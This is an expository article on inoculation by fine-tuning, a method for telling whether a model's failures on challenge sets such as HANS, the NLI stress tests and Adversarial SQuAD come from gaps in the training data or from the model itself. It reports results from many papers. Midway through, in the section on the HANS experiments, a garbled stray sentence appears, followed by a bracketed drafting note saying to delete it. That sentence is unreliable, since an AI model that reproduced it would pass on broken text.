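# Testing whether a model's failure comes from its training data or from the model, by fine-tuning on counter-examples

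## Two explanations for a failure on unusual examples

Inoculation by fine-tuning tests why a trained machine-learning model fails on a particular kind of example. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed training the model a little further on a few examples of that kind to learn whether the original training data lacked such cases or the model cannot handle them.

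Failures on unusual examples usually come from a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a decision rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but doesn't hold in general. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions an image classifier that recognised monkeys well in their usual surroundings but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training pictures, guitars appeared with people. Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule as long as the exceptions are rare. The usual test set doesn't expose the rule either, because its examples come from the same source as the training examples.

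### The task and its training data

Much of the evidence comes from one language task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise says that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis says that they have a house there, the label is neutral, because they may or may not have one.

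The standard training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten sources, including government reports, travel guides, telephone calls and fiction. They asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training portion holds 392,702 pairs. What the workers happened to write largely determined which grammatical patterns it covers and how often.

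A model can learn a lot before it is trained on MNLI. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, mostly by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, researchers add one output layer and continue training on labelled examples of a specific task. A BERT model trained on MNLI therefore learns English grammar mainly in pretraining, but it has to learn how grammar relates to entailment in fine-tuning.

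### A challenge set for three heuristics

A challenge set is a test set built so that a suspected heuristic fails on it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The subsequence heuristic is a special case that also requires those words to be adjacent and in the same order, as with "the lawyer danced" in "The senator near the lawyer danced". The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic that also requires the words to form a complete grammatical unit, as with "the actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

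The premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain exactly the same words, so the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment. This is wrong, because the doctor visiting the lawyer does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The hypothesis differs from a repetition of the premise, which would be entailed, only in who visited whom. Whether the swapped pair is neutral or a contradiction is debatable, since the lawyer may also have visited the doctor, so HANS merges those two labels into one, non-entailment.

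The full HANS set has thirty templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The heuristic gives the right label on half the templates and the wrong label on the other half. McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out simpler reasons for failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs it appears with, so no sentence describes a book reading a student. Where a template depends on a verb taking a certain kind of object or clause, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training pairs. A model that fails on HANS after training on MNLI has therefore been trained on these verbs in the relevant constructions.

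### The 2019 baseline

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence word by word with a recurrent network. SPINN receives a parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. BERT is the pretrained model described above. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, first on MNLI's own test and then on the HANS pairs where each heuristic misleads.

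| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Random guessing between the two labels would score 50%. On the other half of HANS, where the heuristics are right, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. They output entailment for nearly every pair. Where the heuristics fail, BERT correctly labeled about half of the pairs whose hypothesis repeats the clause after "if", but none of the subject-object swaps, such as the doctor and lawyer example.

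HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study of the same population. Three trained linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the correct label was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause their mistakes.

BERT's zero on subject-object swaps was at the unlucky end of the range that repeated fine-tuning produces. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the added output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On the swaps they scored from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, which is still far below chance.

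Later papers have found the same general pattern. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment over ten runs. BERT's accuracy was 52% on HANS as a whole, and it labelled 94.7% of the pairs as entailment, which implies roughly 7% accuracy on the misleading half. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% for BERT on the misleading lexical overlap pairs, again with a large spread between runs.

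### Data gap and model limitation

A score like that has two obvious explanations. One is a data gap, meaning the training data had too few cases to reveal the intended rule. The other is a model limitation, meaning the model cannot learn or apply the rule even when given suitable examples. Liu and colleagues call these dataset weakness and model weakness. More or better examples will fix the first but may do nothing for the second.

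The score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same wrong label on the same pairs. For example, DA and BERT both scored 0% on subject-object swaps in 2019. DA has no access to word order, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" are the same input to it. It must therefore give the same label when the hypothesis repeats the premise as when the hypothesis reverses it, and one of those labels will be wrong. No amount of training data could change that. BERT does have access to word order, so its 0% needs a different explanation.

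Psychologists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how the ability shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and warns that neither passing nor failing one test proves whether a model has an ability. A child, for example, may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question.

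Higher scores from newer models don't settle what went wrong with the older ones either. Min and colleagues got 82% on HANS from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no worked examples in the prompt, and Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, got 88% from the same model with eight. GPT-4o differs from BERT in architecture, size and training data, so the improvement could come from any of them. Size and modern pretraining may not be enough on their own. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS before the paper's remedy, both below chance.

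Both explanations can be true of the same failure. DA is again a clear example, because MNLI contains few pairs that break the lexical overlap heuristic, and DA could not have learned the swaps from any number of them. Less extreme combinations are probably more common. A model might be able to learn the intended rule but need many more examples than a better-suited model would, and then either new data or a new architecture would fix the failure. To reduce the kind of variation they found among their 100 runs, McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest either training sets that represent more linguistic phenomena or models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some rules over others.

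### Indirect evidence from the HANS experiments

McCoy and colleagues asked outright whether the architecture or the training set was to blame, and offered some evidence on each side.

The evidence against the architectures comes from SPINN, which was trained on the same pairs as DA and ESIM but did better on examples where the subsequence and constituent heuristics give the wrong answer. Its accuracy was 6% and 11% respectively, compared with 1% to 3% for the other two models. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics, and that SPINN could use it because of its parse trees, while DA and ESIM could not.

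This seems to me-free arithmetic a weak foundation.

[Drafting slip: delete the one-line paragraph above. The text continues here.]

The SPINN result only weakly supports that inference. On the constituent pairs, SPINN predicted non-entailment 11% of the time when that was right, but also 7% of the time when it was wrong. Much of its advantage may therefore come from predicting entailment slightly less often in general. The 2019 paper also gives only one score per model, so if SPINN's scores vary between runs as BERT's do, a lead of a few points could be due to chance.

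The main evidence for a data gap is BERT's performance on other tasks. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested pretrained BERT on subject-verb agreement without fine-tuning it. He hid the verb in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT scored "is" above "are". On natural sentences with one to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, BERT chose the right form 96% to 97% of the time. Agreement requires a model to find the subject, so McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT very likely had the information it needed for the doctor and lawyer example. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, a much smaller body of text, erased that information. In their view, MNLI didn't make clear how subjects and objects affect entailment.

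That argument is reasonable, but finding a verb's subject is not quite the same as identifying who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how BERT and three other pretrained models represent sentences like "the tiger punched the panther" and their reversed and passive versions. The overall representations reflected sentence structure but hardly reflected which animal punched the other. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did capture the roles reliably. So these models contain the information, but it affects the whole-sentence representation less than Goldberg's scores might suggest. Because a BERT classifier normally predicts its label from such a representation, a model limitation could contribute to the failure alongside the data gap.

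Comparing finished models reveals little more than this, because they differ in too many ways at once. An intervention can hold the model fixed and change only the data. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, did this for nine grammatical patterns on which a small GPT-2 model scored below chance. For each pattern, they replaced 1% of the pretraining text with synthetic documents containing it and retrained the model from scratch, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially on eight of the nine, in one case from 20.9% to 69.4%, while a control model trained with 1% of unrelated synthetic text showed no comparable gains. On the ninth pattern, which concerns the noun that a word like "herself" refers to, accuracy went from 49% to 46%. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not try a share above 1%, so a shortage of data could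 still explain that failure. Their method also needs a full pretraining run for every pattern, which inoculation by fine-tuning avoids by starting from the model that has already failed.

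## The basic test and its three possible results

Liu and colleagues tried inoculation on six challenge sets, five for natural language inference and one for reading comprehension. On two of the sets the models recovered after about a hundred examples, on two they barely changed, and on the other two they improved but got worse at their original task.

### The procedure

The test needs an original dataset and a challenge set, each with separate examples for training and testing. It then has five steps:

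1. Train the model on the original training data in the usual way.
2. Measure its score on the original test set and on the challenge test set.
3. Continue training it on a small sample of challenge examples, and nothing else.
4. Stop when its score on the original development set (a further portion of the original data, kept for such decisions) has gone five epochs without improving. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.
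5. Measure both test scores again, and repeat with larger samples.

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples from each challenge set and took nested smaller samples from those, so each sample includes every example in the smaller ones. If the score rises between 100 and 400 examples, the reason can't be a luckier choice of the first 100.

The samples are small because the aim is to diagnose the original failure. A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. With many thousands, the model could learn the challenge set as a new task, and its recovery would be weak evidence of what it had lacked before.

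Liu and colleagues use performance on the original development set to decide when to stop fine-tuning, because this avoids using up more challenge examples and checks that the model doesn't completely forget its original task. The drawback is that training can stop while the challenge score is still rising.

They also tried several learning rates, from one millionth to one hundredth. The learning rate sets how much the model's weights change at each training step. For each sample size, they reported the rate that gave the best challenge score. This makes a failure to improve more convincing, since none of the rates helped, but a fall on the original test less convincing, because a lower rate might have preserved more of the original score while improving the challenge score slightly less.

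In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) changed this step by choosing the settings with the highest average of the two scores. They called the result lossless inoculation. Their challenge sets were computer-generated inferences about logic and quantity, such as who is taller than whom, with up to 3,000 training examples each. BERT reached about 98% on these sets and lost an average of 1.3 points on MNLI. The older models, ESIM and DA, lost 5.9 and 6.7 points, even though the selection rule was designed to limit such losses. Richardson and colleagues also report that models without the best average were often prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a model learned earlier.

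### Measuring the change

Let O₀ and C₀ be the model's scores on the original and challenge test sets before inoculation, and Oₙ and Cₙ its scores after fine-tuning on n challenge examples. The number n is the dose. Three quantities summarise the result:

- Performance gap: G = O₀ − C₀
- Share of the gap closed at dose n: Rₙ = (Cₙ − C₀) / G
- Loss on the original test at dose n: Lₙ = O₀ − Oₙ

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge test, a gap of 30 points. After fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, it scores 79% on the original test and 77% on the challenge test. It has closed (77 − 50) / 30 = 90% of the gap and lost 1 point on the original test.

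Now suppose that a second model starts from the same two scores and ends at 65% on the original test and 77% on the challenge test. It has also closed 90% of the gap, but it has lost 15 points on the original test. Comparing only its two final scores would be misleading, because the challenge score is now higher and the gap seems to have more than disappeared. Part of that change comes from the model getting worse at its original task. The formula therefore uses the gap from before inoculation, and the loss needs a separate figure.

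The share of the gap closed is also unreliable when the initial gap is small. If the gap is 2.5 points, a one-point change counts as 40% of it.

### What each result suggests

Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes, which later papers often cite by number.

In Outcome 1, the gap closes and the original score holds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original dataset lacked diversity, which is a data gap in the terms used above. A few more examples were enough, with no change to the architecture or the original training, so the model was able to handle such cases all along.

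In Outcome 2, neither score changes. The model still fails after training on the kind of example it lacked. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental weakness of the model, although a failure to learn under one training procedure is weaker evidence than a success.

In Outcome 3, the original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. Liu and colleagues call this case less clear. The challenge examples are teaching the model something that conflicts with the original data. For example, the two datasets might contain the labels in different proportions, or one of them might have an accidental pattern that predicts the label. Neither would show whether the original failure came from the data or from the model.

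They set no threshold for how much of the gap must close or how large a loss counts as damage, and they accept that results can fall in between. For example, a model that closes half the gap and loses two points fits none of the three descriptions.

### The six challenge sets

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built the five inference sets in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They looked at 100 mistakes made by a strong MNLI model, grouped them by apparent cause, and automatically generated large test sets for the causes where this was possible. Four of the five sets are MNLI pairs with a small change that should not affect the label. Jia and Liang (2017) built the sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text from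 the passage. Jia and Liang appended to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

Liu and colleagues used ESIM and DA for the inference sets, and two reading-comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet, for Adversarial SQuAD.

| Challenge set | What is different | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples; original score holds |
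| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples; original score holds |
| Spelling errors | One misspelt word in the hypothesis | No substantial gain; original score holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | No substantial gain; original score holds |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750; original score falls substantially |
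| Adversarial SQuAD | Misleading sentence at the end of the passage | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples; original score falls by about 7% |

The word overlap and negation results are the clearest cases of a data gap. Crowdworkers writing natural hypotheses for MNLI had no reason to add "and true is true", so the models had no chance to learn that the phrase is irrelevant. Once the models had examples, they learned this quickly. But learning to disregard "and false is not true" doesn't mean a model understands negation. Despite its name, the word overlap set doesn't test the lexical overlap heuristic as HANS does, because "and true is true" adds words that the premise usually lacks.

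Spelling errors provide the strongest evidence of a model limitation. ESIM treats each word as a unit, so it processes a misspelling like "ordets" as an unknown word rather than a near match for "orders". To address this, Liu and colleagues trained a version of ESIM that also processes individual letters, but it didn't adapt either. They conclude that the weakness goes beyond how ESIM represents words.

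The length mismatch result is much weaker evidence. ESIM's score on that set was only 2.5 points below its original score, so there was hardly a failure to explain. The result is also odd because the models easily learned to ignore "and true is true" in the hypothesis but made no progress when the phrase was in the premise. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

On Adversarial SQuAD, they suspect the models took advantage of the misleading sentence always being last. Jia and Liang had already found signs of this in 2017, when they trained BiDAF from scratch on a mixture of normal and adversarial passages. Its F1 score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. (F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.) They then moved the misleading sentence to the start and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for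 the model without adversarial training. It seems to have learned to skip the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

### Three rules for the numerical set

ESIM needed only 100 examples to close the gap on the numerical reasoning set. This looks surprising because Naik and colleagues had tested six models on the set, and all of them scored between 21% and 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to learn arithmetic reasoning from so few examples, so they looked for an easier way it could have gotten the answers right.

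They found one in the phrases "more than" and "less than". The set has 7,596 pairs, 2,532 for each label. Three rules applied in order give the correct label for most of them.

| Rule | Pairs it applies to | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has "more than" or "less than": predict contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 | 0 |
| The hypothesis has one of the phrases: predict neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 | 132 |
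| The premise has one of the phrases: predict entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 | 1,231 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 | 1,363 |

The total is about 82%, and none of the rules looks at a number. (The paper's appendix prints 2,446 in one place for the 2,466 in the third row, but only 2,466 gives its total.)

The pattern comes from how Naik and colleagues generated the pairs. To make an entailed pair, they took a sentence such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement", changed the number, and put "less than" or "more than" before the new number, giving "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences in an entailed pair. The first rule finds the half of the contradictions that have a changed number without either phrase.

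By this description, the phrase should be in the hypothesis of the entailed pairs and the premise of the neutral ones, the reverse of the rules above. The published cement example fits Naik and colleagues' description, so Liu and colleagues probably swapped the two sentences somewhere in their analysis. Swapping "premise" and "hypothesis" in the rules would not change any of the counts.

These rules could account for the entire recovery. ESIM scored 77% on MNLI in McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's experiments, so a model with a similar score that learned only the three rules would have more than closed the gap. The rules could also explain why the original score fell. Most ordinary MNLI pairs presumably contain neither phrase, and the first rule would label them all as contradictions.

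This shows that ESIM's quick recovery is not evidence of numerical reasoning, although it doesn't prove that ESIM learned these particular rules. Later researchers tested for numerical reasoning more directly by changing the range of the numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that if a model recovers easily on a challenge set while its score on the original test set falls, the challenge set is probably testing one narrow aspect of a phenomenon rather than the whole.

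### Skewed labels

Liu and colleagues left out a sixth inference set by Naik and colleagues, on antonyms, because every pair in it is labeled "contradiction". Naik and colleagues made these pairs by replacing a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". A model fine-tuned on such pairs can learn to answer "contradiction" every time, which would give it a very high score on the antonym set but only about a third of MNLI right. That would count as Outcome 3, but it wouldn't show whether the model understands antonyms.

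The test therefore assumes that the labels in the challenge examples are fairly balanced. They can easily be unbalanced, because if a heuristic always predicts the same label, none of its counter-examples have that label. For example, the HANS heuristics fail only on non-entailment pairs, so fine-tuning on those pairs alone would reward a model for never predicting entailment. Adding entailment pairs from the other half of HANS can balance the labels.

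A milder skew may have affected a later experiment. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) followed Liu and colleagues' procedure with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. The task was again inference, but the premise was a table of facts from Wikipedia. In one of their two experiments, they edited hypotheses by changing names, numbers or negations, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 300 edited examples. With 100 examples, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on edits that reverse the correct label, but fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the original test. Gupta and colleagues classed this as Outcome 3 and called for better models or training methods.

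However, they had avoided edits involving the neutral label, so the model was fine-tuned only on entailments and contradictions. On original pairs with those two labels, its accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. Most of the overall drop therefore seems to have come from neutral pairs, which would happen if the model had learned to stop predicting neutral. The other experiment, in which they changed facts in the tables, is harder to explain this way because the score on original entailments and contradictions also fell, from 72.0% to 66.1%.

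### Later models

The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2019 had no large-scale pretraining like BERT's, so they had to learn nearly everything about how sentences work from the task's own training data. This matters for the test because a model that has already learned more about language may need fewer examples to adapt and may lose less of what it learned before.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran three pretrained models on the same inference sets without inoculation. RoBERTa scored 90.0% on MNLI's development set, 87.5% on length mismatch and 85.3% on spelling errors, but only 64.3% on word overlap and 59.0% on negation. BERT and XLNet showed the same pattern.

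This supports Liu and colleagues' reading of the word overlap and negation sets. If MNLI was at fault, a better model trained on MNLI should still fail, and all three did. The spelling results are less helpful, because the pretrained models' small losses of 5 to 7 points may not be due to their being better models. A simple recurrent network from before pretraining also lost only 5 points, while a more elaborate one lost 23. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) also reports lower scores on word overlap (about 83%) and negation (about 77%) than on spelling and length (roughly 90%), though the gaps are smaller.

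Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, came closer to repeating the inoculation itself. They used RoBERTa and the same table-based task as the 2021 paper, with five kinds of edit to the hypothesis and 500 fine-tuning examples for each. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 72.7% on the original test. The table shows percentage accuracy and the share of the gap closed, calculated with the formula above.

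| Edit | Challenge, before | Challenge, after | Share of gap closed | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 57.3 | 59.2 | 12% | 75.3 |
| Paraphrase | 67.1 | 66.8 | none | 73.6 |
| Negation | 46.9 | 71.9 | 97% | 66.9 |
| Numbers | 67.2 | 85.4 | 330% | 62.1 |
| Place names | 70.2 | 86.1 | 631% | 55.8 |

Fine-tuning again brings almost no gain on spelling, four years later and with a much stronger model. Performance on negation recovers as it did in 2019, but this time the score on the original test set drops by about 6 points. The new edits also negate the statement itself, whereas the 2019 edits added an irrelevant phrase, so the two negation sets are not really the same test.

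The last two rows resemble the numerical reasoning result from 2019. A share far above 100% means that the model scored much better on the edited examples than it ever had on the original test, which suggests that those examples contain something easy to pick up. Although numbers and places have little in common as reasoning problems, fine-tuning on numbers raised the score for place names to 83.0%, and fine-tuning on place names raised the score for numbers to 84.6%. The model may have learned to favour one label, since the examples the paper prints for both edits turn an entailment into a contradiction.

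Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) reran the Adversarial SQuAD test more directly in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, on 700 randomly chosen challenge examples. Its F1 score on the challenge set rose from 71.0 to 81.3, closing 67% of the initial gap with its SQuAD score, which fell from 86.3 to 84.2. The recovery was close to BiDAF's in 2019, with a smaller drop on SQuAD.

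Chen and Tanrikulu then shuffled the sentences in each passage, so that the misleading one was no longer always last. On this version, the score rose only from 69.1 to 73.9, closing 28% of the gap. Much of the original gain therefore seems to depend on the misleading sentence's position. The true gain could be smaller still, because they don't say that they kept the 700 examples out of the challenge set they tested on.

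A comparison in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) complicates Liu and colleagues' account of Outcome 3. The paper's challenge set tests whether models recognise that "not" reverses an inference. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but with "not" in both sentences the entailment runs the other way. Geiger and colleagues took models trained on SNLI, an earlier inference dataset similar to MNLI, and fine-tuned them on negated pairs. The words swapped in the test pairs differed from those swapped in the training pairs, so memorising particular words would not help.

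Both ESIM and BERT learned the reversal. ESIM's score on the negated pairs rose from 39.4% to 96.2%, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. BERT's score on the negated pairs rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, and its SNLI score fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. Geiger and colleagues chose the settings by the average of both scores, so ESIM's SNLI score fell this far even though it counted in that choice.

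ESIM gives Outcome 3 and BERT gives Outcome 1 with the same original data and challenge set. A conflict between the two datasets can't be the whole reason for ESIM's loss, because BERT fit both.

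## Counting the exceptions already in the training data

A data gap can mean that the original data had no counter-examples to the heuristic, or too few for the model to learn from. Counting them takes no training, so it makes sense to do this before adding more. The count alone can mislead, though, because some counter-examples help a model more than others, and models learn counter-examples more slowly than ordinary examples.

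### Counter-examples in MNLI

A researcher can count the exceptions by writing the heuristic as a rule that a program can apply, finding every training example the rule covers, and comparing the rule's answer with the label. McCoy and colleagues report that the lexical overlap heuristic covers only 2,419 of the training pairs in MNLI. It gives the right label for 2,158 of them and the wrong one for 261. The heuristic is therefore right for 89% of the pairs it covers, and the counter-examples make up less than 0.07% of the training data.

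Someone also has to read the counter-examples, because a second heuristic may explain some of them. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning that a missing negation means contradiction, while still ignoring word order. That leaves 128 pairs, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

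In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 counter-examples in the same training set, nearly three times as many, and called them minority examples. They included every neutral or contradictory pair in which all the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues define the heuristic in almost the same terms, but their definition doesn't specify whether neutral pairs count. Neither definition covers capital letters, punctuation, or a word that occurs twice in the hypothesis and once in the premise.

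Most of the difference comes from pairs classed as plain lexical overlap, which seems to mean that the hypothesis is not a continuous stretch of the premise. Tu and colleagues put 85% of their pairs, about 620, in this class, while the 2019 count has only 189. The two counts are much closer for the remaining pairs, at about 110 and 72. A looser way of matching single words would produce this pattern, but the published definitions don't settle whether that is the cause.

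*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports a third count, 782 such pairs in a subset of about 66,000 MNLI pairs. That is more than Tu and colleagues found in the whole training set, so the two papers must have matched words differently. All three counts are around 0.2% of MNLI or less, so such pairs are clearly rare, but an exact count means little without its matching rule.

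### Whether the scores follow the counts

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on all of HANS, where chance is 50%. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%. The usual pretrained version, BERT-base, scored 62.5%, and BERT-large, with three times as many parameters, scored 71.4%. RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as BERT-large but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

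As in 2019, the averages combine very uneven scores. In tests by Rajaee and colleagues, BERT-base scored 63.9% overall but only 29.3% on examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

Tu and colleagues say the pretrained models do better because they can learn from the few counter-examples in MNLI. If that is right, the models should do better on the parts of HANS that have more counter-examples in the training data. We can make a rough check with the published numbers. HANS tests each heuristic on pairs that don't fall under a narrower one, so subtracting the narrower counts from the broader ones gives the number of MNLI pairs that correspond to each part. The last two columns show the percentage accuracy on the two halves of each part.

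| Part of HANS | MNLI pairs for the heuristic | MNLI pairs against it | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 884 | 189 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| Subsequence | 270 | 14 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Both models do best where counter-examples are most common and worst where there are hardly any. There are only three data points, and the parts of HANS may simply differ in difficulty, but Tu and colleagues' explanation predicts this order.

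For a more direct test, they removed counter-examples and retrained the models. They sorted the non-entailment pairs in MNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then removed more and more pairs, starting with the highest share. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

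However, the experiment removed 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, which is roughly 35 times the 727 with complete overlap. So it doesn't show that a few hundred pairs make the difference. Nearly all the removed pairs fell just short of complete overlap, with at least one hypothesis word missing from the premise. If the decisive examples include thousands of these pairs, such examples are much less rare than the count of 727 suggests.

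It isn't obvious why near misses should matter so much. In a typical one, the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women. A model can get this pair right from the new word alone, without using word order. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT, trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, handles such pairs well. It was right on 83.0% of non-entailment pairs with at least 80% but not complete overlap, but on only 13.3% of those with complete overlap.

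One possible reason is that removing the 25,000 near misses (high-overlap, non-entailment pairs) makes high overlap a much better predictor of entailment. Random removal leaves the mix of labels among high-overlap pairs about the same, so it doesn't control for this. Near misses are worth counting separately from full counter-examples, since both may affect what the model learns.

### Giving existing counter-examples more weight

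If the original data already contains useful counter-examples, a model might improve without any new ones. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. They trained a very simple model, which averages the words in each sentence, on MNLI and collected the 63,390 pairs that it either never learned or learned and later got wrong. Entailment pairs share more words than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but fewer among these hard pairs.

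They then trained BERT for three epochs on all of MNLI and three more on the hard pairs alone. Its HANS score rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI score fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. With the same number of random pairs in the second stage, BERT scored only 63.6% on HANS. Part of BERT's failure therefore came from how little weight the hard pairs had in ordinary training.

Rajaee and colleagues repeated the method and checked how much of the gain came from the counter-examples. On the misleading half of HANS, the second stage raised BERT from 29.3% to 55.9% and RoBERTa from 48.2% to 69.7%. Without the 782 complete-overlap counter-examples in that stage, the scores were 50.3% and 66.1%. Without all 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap, they were 51.1% and 60.8%. Because most of the gain remained, Rajaee and colleagues conclude that high-overlap non-entailment pairs are not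 the main reason the method works.

This need not contradict the 2020 removal experiment, because the two tested different things. Rajaee and colleagues removed the pairs only from the second stage of training, after both models had already trained on them in the first. Their result shows that repeating these particular pairs isn't essential, but it can't show what the models would do if they had never trained on them.

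### Word swaps in questions

The same kind of count is even lower for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions in which the model has to decide whether the two questions are paraphrases. One heuristic is to answer "paraphrase" whenever both questions contain the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found about 1,000 pairs with identical words, of which only 20%, or about 200, were counter-examples that were not paraphrases. Tu and colleagues counted 247, but reported 228 in a later experiment.

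Zhang and colleagues built PAWS, a challenge set for this heuristic. A program swapped words in real questions to produce pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". People then corrected the sentences and judged whether each pair meant the same thing.

Pretraining helped far less on PAWS than on HANS. In Tu and colleagues' tests, BERT scored 40.6% on PAWS without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and RoBERTa-base scored 42.6%. PAWS needs a different baseline from HANS because its labels are unbalanced. According to *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022), 28.2% of the 677 test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score 28.2% and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8%.

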